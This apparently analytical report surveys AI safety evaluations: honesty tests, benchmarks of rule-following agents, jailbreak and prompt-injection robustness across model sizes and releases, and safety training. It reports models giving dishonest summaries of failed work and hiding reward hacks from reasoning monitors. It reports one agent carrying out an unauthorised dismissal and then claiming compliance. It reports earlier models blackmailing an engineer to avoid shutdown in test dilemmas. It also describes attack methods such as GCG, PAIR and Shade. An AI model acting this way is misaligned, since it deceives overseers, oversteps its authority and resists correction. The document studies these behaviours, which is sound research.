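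Stronger models don't consistently guess less in other situations either. Anthropic also measures how often a model admits that it lacks a tool it needs, such as a way to run code, and how often it points out that a file or earlier conversation mentioned in the prompt is missing. Another test instructs the model to stay in character as a human while the user indirectly probes whether it is human, for example by asking to meet in person. The table gives the percentage of honest responses.

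| | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits that a tool is unavailable | 89 | 95 | 85 | 87 |
| Points out missing material | 92 | 91 | 94 | 82 |
| Discloses that it is an AI, indirect questions | 48 | 59 | 71 | 58 |

No model leads on all three tests. Opus 4.8 invented responses to missing material 9% of the time, and Mythos 5 did so 18% of the time. Anthropic relates this to the results on factual questions, since a model more likely to attempt an answer will be right more often and also make more things up.

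The last row also shows how much an honesty score depends on the wording of the test. In an older version of the persona test, users mostly asked directly whether they were talking to a human, and Mythos 5 told the truth 99% of the time. With stronger orders to stay in character and indirect questions, it told the truth 58% of the time.

In one honesty test, Anthropic asks a model about something that doesn't exist, first directly and then in a question that assumes it exists. The model passes only if it rejects the premise both times. Opus 4.8 did best and Mythos 5 came second. In a related test, the user proposes a wrong answer to a science or mathematics problem, and the model has to reach the right one anyway. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview tied on this test, ahead of all the Opus models. Capability seems to help most when a model can find the falsehood by working through the problem.

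Some of these failures may be lies rather than errors. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 described in detail an image that it had never received. When Anthropic used a tool to translate the model's internal activity into text, the translations repeatedly described the answer as a fabrication. Anthropic warns that the tool can also produce fabricated content, so this is suggestive evidence that the model internally represented the image as missing.

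### Admitting failures in finished work

People who delegate work to an agent often read only its final summary. To test these summaries, Anthropic gives a model the record of a coding session that clearly went wrong, with failing tests or missing features, and asks it to summarize the work. Some requests add that the work looks great. Anthropic counts a summary as dishonest if it doesn't volunteer the failures.

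Honesty can improve very quickly. Earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time, whereas Opus 4.8 rarely did. Mythos 5 was slightly less honest than Opus 4.8 but far more honest than every other Claude model in the comparison.

The choice of sessions may exaggerate the improvement. Anthropic took them from previous training runs in which the model had gone on to mislead the user. A newer model may fail in different situations, which the test would miss. Anthropic points out the same problem in its test of unavailable tools, where it chose prompts on which Opus 4.6 had failed, which lowered that model's score relative to the others. The coding sessions are also shorter than those in which such failures occur in practice. In its own use of Mythos 5, Anthropic noticed a case in which the model said it had tested its work from end to end when it hadn't.

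In another of Anthropic's tests, a model comes across leaked answers while working on a problem. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 were the only models that reported the leak without being asked. Even when the system prompt told Mythos 5 to report leaks, it failed to about a quarter of the time. When the prompt described using leaked answers as cheating, every Claude model became less likely to mention that it had used them. If someone asked directly afterwards, the models nearly always admitted it.

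### When a penalty hides the shortcuts

Google encountered a related problem during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacks to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a good grade without doing the task as intended. The run did not contribute to any released model. The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

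During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, which would have looked like a large improvement to anyone monitoring only the reasoning. But features typical of hacked solutions became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 1,260 hacks at the end for every 1,000 at the start. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459, while openly discussed hacks would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. The 61% fall in the wording therefore greatly overstates even the decline in open hacking.

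In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the training process, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a frontier model. Google cites this result as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

A count of admissions can therefore improve while behavior gets worse. Anthropic's test of code summaries is less vulnerable because the testers know about the failures in advance and count silence about them as dishonesty. Monitors that rely on a model to reveal its own shortcuts have no advance list of failures to check against.

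### Simple instructions, worded ten ways

Models now follow simple format instructions almost perfectly. IFEval, a widely used benchmark, has 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum word count or a specific answer format. OpenAI's GPT-5 passes 95.9% of them.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, wrote ten versions of each prompt. Some only reword it, while others change a detail, such as the required number of words, or add a request that doesn't conflict with the original. A model passes only if it satisfies the original type of requirement in all ten versions. Unlike pass^10, this test varies the prompt, so it more closely reflects what ten users who want much the same thing would experience.

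By this standard, GPT-5's score falls by 18.3%, from about 96% on the original prompts to about 78% on the sets. If its failures were independent, the score would have fallen to 66%, so they cluster on certain sets, much as agents' failures cluster on certain tasks.

Older and smaller models lose far more when they have to pass all ten versions of a prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score drops by 54.7%, and that of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, drops by 61.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore passed at most 45.3% of the sets of ten. It kept 45% of its original score, while GPT-5 kept 82%, so from the older model to the newer one, the all-versions score grew by a factor 1.8 times as large as the single-prompt score did. On this proportional scale, the reliability of simple instruction-following has improved faster than the single-prompt score, which was approaching its ceiling.

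Models can also rank differently on the two scores. Google's Gemma-3-IT-27B is 17th of 46 models on the original prompts and seventh when models have to pass all ten versions.

In a test like this, one faulty version of a prompt makes its whole set impossible to pass. If 1% of the versions were faulty and the faults were spread at random, nearly 10% of the sets would be affected. Dong and colleagues screened the versions with a language model that caught 898 of 900 faulty ones in a trial, so faulty prompts probably explain little of the loss.

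Small changes to an instruction can make a model stop following it. When Dong and colleagues raised a word limit from 600 to 610, Qwen3-8B failed many prompts that it had passed. If a program can check a rule, the software can sample several answers and return one that passes. With this method, Qwen3-4B overtook the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. The method doesn't work for a rule that nobody can check until after the agent has acted.

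### Fifty rules at once

Suppose an assistant has to follow 50 rules and follows each of them in 99% of runs. If the failures are independent, it follows all 50 in 60.5% of runs (0.99⁵⁰) and breaks at least one in the other 39.5%.

| Adherence to each rule | Runs in which all 50 rules hold |
|---|---|
| 95% | 7.7% |
| 99% | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 95.1% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% |

To keep all 50 rules in 99% of runs, the assistant could break each one only about once in 5,000 runs.

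Failures are often not independent. If the assistant overlooks the whole rulebook in 1% of runs and follows it perfectly in the rest, all 50 rules hold 99% of the time. At the other extreme, each rule still fails in 1% of runs but no two fail in the same run, so all 50 hold only 50% of the time. Conflicting rules push the result toward 50%. For example, an assistant that must include every warning and also stay under a word limit will tend to break one rule to keep the other.

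Averages over rules can also mislead. If the assistant always follows 49 of the 50 rules and follows the last one half the time, its average adherence is still 99%, but it breaks a rule in half of all runs. Uneven reliability across prompts helps, but uneven reliability across rules hurts when all the rules apply at once and failures are independent, because one weak rule can make the whole run fail.

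### Following a company handbook

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on many rules at once. Each of the 65 tasks places an agent in a fictional company with email, chat, files and a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The request is ordinary, such as dealing with the day's unread emails, but the handbook determines what the agent may do. Every task alters the handbook's names, thresholds or procedures, so an agent can't rely on rules it has seen before. Code checks an average of 12.7 criteria per task, and the agent must meet all of them to pass.

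Claude Fable 5 had the best result in July 2026, at 36.2%. A month earlier, no model had scored above 21.9%. The table compares earlier and later models from four companies at matching effort settings.

| Earlier model | Score | Later model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.9% | Claude Fable 5 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.5% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.9% | Grok 4.5 | 15.8% |
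| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11.2% | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 5.0% |

Two of the four pairs improved a lot, one stayed level and one got worse. Each score is an average of 260 runs, four for each task, so differences of two or three points mean little. The scores also don't show what share of tasks an agent would pass in all four runs, though that share can't be higher than the average.

These scores mix task capability with safety. About 72% of the criteria require the agent to produce something, such as a correct spreadsheet, and the other 28% forbid actions, such as sending a claim to an insurer too early. An agent can therefore fail by leaving work undone, without doing anything forbidden.

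If each task had 12.7 criteria and failures were independent, Fable 5's score would imply that it meets each criterion about 92% of the time, and Opus 4.8's score about 89%. Fable 5 would then fail about a third fewer criteria than Opus 4.8, even though its all-criteria score is two thirds higher. An all-criteria score can therefore rise quickly with only a moderate improvement on each criterion.

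The failures are not independent. When Panavas and colleagues forgave one failed criterion per run, Opus 4.8's score rose to about 46% and GPT-5.5's to about 32%. With independent failures, both would have reached about 57%. GPT-5.5 has fewer near misses than Opus 4.8, although their strict scores are almost the same.

One of the tasks shows how a single decision can break many rules. Under the handbook, only two named people may authorize a dismissal. A vice president who is not one of them emails the agent an order to dismiss an employee at once. GPT-5.5 complied in every run that Panavas and colleagues examined. It filed the ticket, revoked the employee's access, requested final pay, announced the departure and updated the staff list. In one run it first searched for the required authorization, found none and proceeded anyway. The email resembles a prompt injection, except that nobody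 wrote it to deceive the agent.

Nearly every failed run ended with the agent confidently stating that it had followed the handbook, and these statements were dishonest in different ways. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent an insurer a request based on a laboratory result that was one day out of date. It overclaimed when it reported that it had followed the procedure strictly, because it had never opened the file, whose name contained the date. GPT-5.5 came closer to lying when it described the unauthorized dismissal as the completion of required steps, because in at least one run it had established that the authorization was missing.

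Opus 4.8 had to check that a manager had approved a $7,500 item, but the only approval came from the junior analyst who had spent the money. The model looked up the analyst's account, confused the analyst with the company's financial controller in its reasoning, and cleared the item. It then assured the real controller that every item over $5,000 had a documented approval. The model reported what it had concluded, so more honest reporting would not have helped.

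## Experiments that vary model size, compute or training

Successive models from one company differ in size, training data, safety training and safeguards, so comparing them can't show which change made a model safer. Some researchers therefore vary one of these at a time. They mostly work with small open models, because outsiders can't retrain a frontier model.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

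*Safetywashing* (2024) used a cruder method, comparing scores on safety benchmarks with a general capability score and with training compute. Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability, including tests of truthfulness and of resistance to a fixed set of attacks. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. Scores on tests of bias, calibration and resistance to attacks that adapt to the model had little connection with capability. More capable models tended to do worse on tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and of dangerous knowledge about weapons.

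These correlations describe the benchmarks and models of 2024. The models differed in both size and training, so the correlations can't separate the effects of the two. But they suggest that "safety" is too broad a category to improve at a single rate. Later experiments also find a gap between fixed and adaptive attacks.

### Larger models under attack

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of model size much better. They used Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data, in sizes from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They trained each model to classify text, such as deciding whether an email is spam, then used GCG to search for a few meaningless tokens that would change the model's answer when added to the end of the text. They counted only texts the model had classified correctly before the attack, so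 a weak model's ordinary mistakes did not count as successful attacks.

Without safety training, larger models resisted the attack better on some tasks but not on others. When the task was to judge whether a film review was positive, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On a spam task, it succeeded more often against a 6.7-billion-parameter model than against one a fiftieth of its size. Size made no difference when the task was to say which of two words was longer.

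The results were more regular for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 chat models, which had already received safety training. The share of plain harmful requests they refused rose from 56% at 0.5 billion parameters to 98% at 14 billion, and the larger models also resisted GCG better. Howe and colleagues think this is because larger models learn more from the same safety training.

The benefit of a larger model depends on the attack. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, gave attackers ten steps per request against the same Qwen2.5 family. GCG's success rate fell from 99% against the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 73% against the 7-billion-parameter model. Another attack, which needs much less compute, picks at random from eight ready-made disguises for the request, such as role-play. Its success rate fell only from 99% to 94%.

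Ehghaghi and colleagues also measured how much computation an attacker needs to succeed on half the requests. For the GCG attack, this rose 20-fold from the smallest model to the largest, which they describe as strong protection. But the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each query takes about 15 times as much computation. Only the remaining factor of about 1.3 can come from better resistance.

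### Attack and defense spending

In adversarial training, developers train a model on successful attacks. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 of the attacked texts to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computation in total because each round required more.

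The researchers held the attack success rate at 2% and plotted the computation needed for one attack against the computation used for adversarial training, both on logarithmic scales. If the slope is *s*, a defender who uses *x* times as much computation forces the attacker to use *x*ˢ times as much. At a slope of 1, doubling the defender's computation doubles the attacker's. The slope was below 1 at every model size, though the paper gives no individual values. At a hypothetical slope of 0.5, a defender who used 100 times as much computation would force the attacker to use only ten times as much.

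This result favors attackers, but Howe and colleagues are more optimistic about the long run. Proportionally the same amount of compute for adversarial training produced more resistance in larger models. If that continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more compute than defending it. They present this as an extrapolation, and it goes far beyond the evidence, which comes from small classifiers and one kind of defense. The comparison is also between a one-time use of compute and a recurring one, since the defender trains the model once, while an attacker using this version of GCG has to search again for every new text.

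### More time to reason

Developers can also let a model write more reasoning before it answers, which generally makes it better at its tasks. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) tested how more reasoning affects resistance to attacks in OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, without any adversarial training for the tasks studied. In one test, a web page contained both the answer to a question and hidden instructions to reply "COMPROMISED". With enough reasoning, the observed success rate of this prompt injection fell to zero in most settings. Attacks designed to produce wrong answers to arithmetic problems also failed more often as reasoning increased.

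Extra reasoning did little to make refusals more reliable. However long the model reasoned, an automated attacker that learned from its own failures usually got an answer to a harmful request within a few attempts. The researchers attribute this to ambiguity in what OpenAI's policy prohibits. The attacker would remove the harmful purpose from a request until answering it no longer clearly broke the policy, but the grader still counted the answer as harmful. More reasoning can't resolve that ambiguity, although it can help a model apply a clear rule.

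In a separate test, 40 people who didn't know how much reasoning o1-preview was using tried to make it break its content policies. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at the highest. If all attempts at the same level were equally likely to succeed, the chance of success fell from about 9% to about 4%. But each average is based on only 20 successes, so the difference is about two standard errors, and the three levels in between all averaged close to 16 attempts.

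Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found much the same pattern in 12 open models. When they raised QwQ-32B's reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of injected instructions it ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. Its failures fell by a factor of 2.6 with up to 160 times as much reasoning. Extra reasoning again made little difference to how often models refused harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every limit.

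The benefit can reverse if attackers can read the reasoning. When Wu and colleagues counted injected content anywhere in the reasoning as a failure, the robustness of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell from about 90% to under 20% as its reasoning grew longer. If each token has at least a probability *p* of revealing something forbidden, the chance that *L* tokens do so is at least 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴸ, the same formula as for repeated attacks. The harm depends on the attack, since a secret key is compromised as soon as it appears in visible reasoning, whereas an instruction that the model considers and then rejects may do no harm.

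The benefit of more reasoning also depends on the model's input. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) describes a test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified manipulated images from descriptions written by LLaVA-v1.5. It found that up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning did not make Claude more robust, probably because the manipulation had already corrupted the descriptions.

### Random and systematic errors

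A model can fail because it consistently does the wrong thing or because its behavior varies from run to run. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) separates these by splitting a model's error into squared bias, which is systematic, and variance, which is random. It defines error-incoherence as the share of error due to variance.

If an agent either passes or fails a task, and passes with probability *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)², the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and they add up to the failure rate, 1 − *p*. Over a set of tasks, error-incoherence is therefore the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) divided by the sum of 1 − *p*, which is the chance that a second run succeeds where the first one failed. A high value helps someone who can retry a task, but it also helps an attacker who repeats a refused request.

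Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk, usually running each question at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their errors. Harder questions take longer, but difficulty doesn't explain the whole effect. When they split the runs on each question or task at the median length, the longer runs were much less consistent, though about equally accurate.

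Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more systematic on easy questions and tended to be more random on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Together with Rabanser and colleagues' finding that small agents are often at least as consistent as large ones, this suggests that scale alone won't make agents consistent on difficult work.

Averaging several answers reduces random error, dividing the variance by the number of answers, but leaves the bias unchanged. An agent can't average over several attempts at an irreversible action, however. Asking for longer reasoning also made most of the models slightly more consistent.

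Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence comes mainly from tasks with a clear right answer, where the training goal probably didn't cause the errors. They warn that if developers train a model toward a badly specified goal, systematic errors could dominate as other errors shrink.

### Clinical questions

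*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on the same 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions. A radiologist had marked the wrong options that could plausibly lead to serious harm, and choosing one of these counted as a high-risk error. A high-risk error counted as dangerously overconfident if the model gave the same answer consistently when asked repeatedly.

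The table gives averages over all models, in percent. The third column is the high-risk rate divided by the rate of wrong answers.

| Information given with the question | Wrong answers | High-risk errors | High-risk share of wrong answers | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 12.0 | 45 | 8.0 |
| Retrieved articles | 24.0 | 9.6 | 40 | 5.7 |
| Report from a multi-step search | 21.9 | 10.3 | 47 | 8.0 |
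| As much retrieved text as fits | 26.0 | 10.6 | 41 | 6.0 |
| Evidence written by clinicians | 5.9 | 2.6 | 44 | 1.6 |
| The same, plus a distracting sentence | 7.5 | 3.5 | 47 | 2.3 |

Wind and colleagues conclude that safety did not track accuracy, but their averages only partly support this. High-risk errors make up 40% to 47% of wrong answers in every condition. With clinicians' evidence, wrong answers fell by a factor of 4.5 and high-risk errors by a factor of 4.6. Multi-step search is the best example of a divergence. It produced fewer wrong answers than simple retrieval but showed dangerous overconfidence more often. Its rate of high-risk errors was also 0.7 points higher, a difference of between one and two questions out of 200.

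The study provides less evidence about model size, because its models range from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters but also differ in data, design and training. Wind and colleagues therefore call this part of the analysis descriptive. They attribute 45% of the variation in high-risk errors to the information given and 8% to the model family. Differences in size within a family fall into the 43% that neither factor nor their interaction explains, so these figures don't show that information matters more than size. The clinicians also knew the right answers when they wrote the evidence, so hospitals couldn't expect the same improvement.

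Letting eight of the models answer repeatedly and take a majority vote barely helped. With no added information, high-risk errors fell from 9.4% to 9.1%. Such a small drop would be expected if most of these errors are systematic. On the 15 worst questions, more than half of all the models chose a high-risk answer.

### How severe the errors are

Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, asks whether models with the same error rate make equally serious errors. Wang gave 21 open models 10,000 factual questions, and other models graded each answer from 0 for correct to 4 for a confident fabrication. Above a cutoff, the number of errors at least as severe as *m* roughly follows a formula from the study of earthquakes:

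log₁₀ *N*(*m*) = *a* − *bm*

Errors become 10ᵇ times rarer with each extra point of severity, so a smaller *b* means that a larger share of the errors above the cutoff are severe. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both gave faulty answers to 58.6% of the questions, but with each extra point, errors became about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek-V3.2 (*b* = 0.655) and 13 times rarer for Ministral-14B (*b* = 1.122).

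Wang counts 85 pairs of models, out of a possible 210, whose error rates were within five percentage points but whose confidence intervals for *b* did not overlap. This count uses human ratings, and it is hard to reconcile with the description of those ratings, which covered about 35 answers from each of only 15 models, or 105 possible pairs. The automatic graders give 31 pairs, which is still enough to show that models with similar error rates can differ in the severity of their errors.

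Among models that use all their parameters for every token, larger ones had smaller values of *b*. The rank correlation was −0.56 with the automatic graders and −0.86 with the human ratings. Larger models may still make fewer severe errors. Suppose a small model makes 1,000 errors, 100 of them severe, and a large model makes 500, 75 of them severe. The number of severe errors falls by a quarter, even though their share of all errors rises from 10% to 15%.

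The correlation also depends on how it is calculated. It shrinks to −0.20, which is not statistically significant, when Wang controls for the error rate. Wang normally chose a separate cutoff for each model, but with a single cutoff of 0.5 the correlation becomes +0.79, and larger models appear to have a smaller share of severe errors. The models covered only about a tenfold range of sizes and included no proprietary frontier models. At most, the result suggests that severe errors may decline more slowly with size than minor ones.

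### What training rewards

A gap between safety and capability could arise because they respond to different rewards. Tulu 3, an open family of models built on Llama 3.1, allows a partial test because its developers released the same 8-billion-parameter model after each stage of training. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked all four versions with GCG, the ready-made disguises and PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request after each refusal. The table gives the attack success rate after ten steps, in percent.

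| Version | GCG | PAIR | Ready-made disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any of these stages | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After imitating example answers | 31 | 42 | 50 |
| After learning which of two answers people prefer | 52 | 75 | 67 |
| After rewards for answers a program can check | 54 | 79 | 90 |

The model learned to refuse by imitating examples, and later training stages undid much of that. Developers add these stages mainly to make answers more useful and accurate, so a model of the same size can become more capable while its refusals weaken. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too few attacks, and that a simple reward for right answers can make refusals less reliable. They did not test this by changing the rewards, and they looked at only one family of models. Developers may be able to avoid the weakening by rewarding refusals during the later stages.

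This explanation fits several results on honesty and reasoning. Grading that gives no credit for "I don't know" rewards guessing. When Google accidentally penalized reward hacks in a model's written reasoning during a small training run, the model left more of its shortcuts unmentioned. More reasoning helps most with tasks that have a clear right answer, which are also the easiest to reward correctly.

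### How far safety training carries over

Another explanation is that safety training works mainly in situations close to those it covered. Howe and colleagues trained their classifiers against attacks that add text to the end of a prompt, then tested them with the text in other positions. Larger models generalized better, but only to an attack similar to the one in training. When the text was inserted 90% of the way through the prompt, they kept most of their resistance, while smaller models kept less. No model resisted reliably when the text was at the beginning.

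Safety training can weaken a model against an unfamiliar attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training on attacks in ordinary language. The extra training cut the success rate of PAIR, which uses ordinary language, from 98% to 75%, but raised that of GCG, which uses odd strings of tokens, from 36% to 67%. Per unit of the attacker's computation, the model also became easier to exploit for cybercrime and other illegal activities, but harder to exploit for harassment.

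Work at Anthropic is more encouraging. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which earlier models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), the company attributes this behavior mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. If so, the text that made the models capable also contributed to the blackmail, which later training had to correct.

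Kutasov and colleagues found that training an older Claude model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its misbehavior in the test to about zero, although its role in training was quite different from its role in the test. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a secondhand summary, reports that training on good responses cut blackmail from 22% to 15%, while training on the same responses with ethical reasoning included cut it to 3%.

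Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on this test, whereas Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of cases. This rapid fall shows that a safety behavior can improve at least as fast as capability when a developer works on it directly. But the test is well known, and the audits show that a good score on it doesn't guarantee good behavior elsewhere.

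The effect of safety training can also depend on what a model learned earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, then on examples of good behavior. Two models given identical examples could adopt different values if the earlier documents had described different specifications. A developer who reuses safety training on a new base model therefore can't assume it will have the same effect, even if the new model is more capable.

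## Tests published at each model release

Developers usually publish a system card with each frontier model. The tests in these cards cover the models people use, and developers often repeat them from one release to the next. For prompt injection, Anthropic reports how often attacks succeed after one attempt and after many, so readers can track both rates across its Claude models.

An attacker can get many attempts at an injection without being persistent. Anthropic points out that someone can send the same email with hidden instructions to a thousand inboxes, and every agent that summarizes one of those inboxes will read it.

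### Two hundred attempts per scenario

Several of Anthropic's injection tests use Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios against older Claude models, then runs it unchanged against newer ones, with 200 attempts per scenario. The attack success rate at 1 is the share of all attempts that succeed, and the rate at 200 is the share of scenarios with at least one success.

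The longest series comes from tests in which the agent operates a computer through its graphical interface. The models below used extended thinking and had no safeguards aimed specifically at injections.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Single attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken within 200 attempts, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February | 17.8% | 11 |
| Mythos Preview | April | 0.43% | 3 |
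| Opus 4.8 | May | 7.14% | 7 |
| Mythos 5 | June | 0.82% | 4 |
| Sonnet 5 | June | 2.25% | 4 |
| Opus 5 | July | 0.18% | 1 |
| Fable 5.1 | September | 0.07% | 2 |

For Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports a success rate by the 200th attempt of 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14.

Among the three Opus models, the single-attempt rate fell about a hundredfold in five months, and the number of broken scenarios fell from eleven to one. The trend is less steady across all the models, since Mythos Preview was more resistant than the two models released after it. The test of Opus 4.6 may also have used an earlier version of Shade.

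A model's resistance to attacks in one setting is a poor guide to its resistance in another. VentureBeat reports that no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in a coding environment, although the same model was the weakest in the table above. Four months later, Shade succeeded in 7.03% of coding attempts against Opus 4.8. Gray Swan had by then trained the coding attacker against Sonnet 4.6 and other models, so Opus 4.8 probably faced a newer version, and the higher rate doesn't show that it is the weaker model.

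### Failures at one attempt and at many

The next table shows how much failures fell between two models that Anthropic tested side by side in June and between two that it tested in September. A factor of 2 means that failures halved.

| Test | Single attempts that succeeded | Factor | Broken after many attempts | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5** | | | | |
| Shade, coding | 7.03% to 0.45% | 15.6 | 23 to 8 of 40, after 200 | 2.9 |
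| Shade, computer use | 7.14% to 0.82% | 8.7 | 7 to 4 of 14, after 200 | 1.8 |
| Browser | 31.5% to 29.7% | 1.1 | 81 to 71 of 129, after 10 | 1.1 |
| Agent Red Teaming | 0.1% to 0.1% | unclear | 9.6% to 4.8%, after 100 | 2.0 |
| **Fable 5 to Fable 5.1** | | | | |
| Shade, coding | 9.70% to 9.26% | 1.0 | 31 to 31 of 40, after 200 | 1.0 |
| Stronger Shade, coding | 86.87% to 56.87% | 1.5 | 40 to 38 of 40, after 200 | 1.1 |
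| Shade, computer use | 2.50% to 0.07% | 35 | 6 to 2 of 14, after 200 | 3.0 |
| Browser | 6.04% to 2.64% | 2.3 | 18 to 10 of 110, after 10 | 1.8 |
| Indirect Prompt Injection | 0.6% to 0.1% | 6 | 6.5% to 1.0%, after 15 | 6.5 |

When Shade's single-attempt success rate fell steeply, its success rate after 200 attempts fell much less, as expected with repeated trials. On the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, the success rate fell by about the same factor for one attempt and for 15. Rates there are so low that few scenarios come close to certain failure within 15 attempts, so the success rate grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts. The single-attempt factor is imprecise, however. Anthropic's per-run figures give rates of about 1.25% for Fable 5 and 0.07% for Fable 5.1, an 18-fold fall. The difference between this and the single-attempt factor may come from how Gray Swan averages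 over scenarios. Fable 5.1's rate is also based on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs.

On the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, both models have a single-attempt failure rate of 0.1%. Anything from 0.05% to 0.15% rounds to that figure, so the true rate could have fallen threefold or even risen. The failure rate after 100 attempts fell from 9.6% to 4.8%. When failures are this rare, a test with many attempts can show progress that a single-attempt rate misses.

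### Fixed attacks age

The two named benchmarks use attacks that people devised in public competitions. For Indirect Prompt Injection, Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models. They cover 37 scenarios, with outcomes such as stolen data and unintended payments. Anthropic leaves models that competitors had targeted directly out of the comparison, because many attacks were tailored to them. This makes the comparison fairer, but it means the remaining models face attacks written for other models.

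Shade adapts to the scenarios but not to the newest model. In September, Gray Swan tried a version of Shade on the same 40 coding scenarios after training it for longer on more varied attacks.

| Model, with thinking | Older Shade, single attempts | Stronger Shade, single attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |

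Opus 5 looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the older attacker, but clearly less robust against the stronger one. Opus 5's failure rate rose 34-fold with the stronger attacker, although the model had not changed. The hundredfold improvement among the Opus models on computer use may therefore partly reflect an attacker that was too weak to test the newer models well. Measuring how much of the improvement is real would require a retrained attacker.

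Anthropic considers the stronger test too favorable to attackers, since a real attacker can't train on the exact task and risks detection with every attempt. That is a fair reason not to treat 57% as a real-world rate. But the older test is too restrictive, because a real attacker isn't limited to a version of Shade trained on earlier models.

### When a safeguard calls in a weaker model

The classifiers that distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5 screen for dangerous requests about cybersecurity and other sensitive subjects. If a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, an older model, often Opus 4.8, answers instead. This fallback greatly affected the injection results.

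In June, Anthropic ran the Shade coding test on Mythos 5 without the fallback. With injection safeguards on, 0.41% of attacks succeeded, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8 (figures repeated in Digital Applied, 2026). In September, Anthropic tested Fable 5 with the fallback active, and 2.42% succeeded. The fivefold improvement disappeared because Opus 4.8 answered 99% of the requests.

The fallback also explains much of Fable 5.1's result. Against the stronger version of Shade, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests to Fable 5.1, and every successful attack came from those answers rather than from the 2,826 requests Fable 5.1 answered itself. The classifier did not select those 2,826 requests at random, so they may have been easier to resist, but Fable 5.1 is probably much more robust than its 57% result indicates.

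According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the new safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average, so most users get Fable itself most of the time. But in a session with a prompt injection, the hidden instructions may themselves trigger the classifier and bring in the weaker model.

In Anthropic's coding tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) writes that this was true of all the tests, but 8 of the 29 successful attacks in the browser test and four of the five on the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark worked on Fable 5.1 itself. According to paddo, the safeguards also lower Fable 5.1's score on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench by 5.1 points, on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

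### Capability and safety in one set of models

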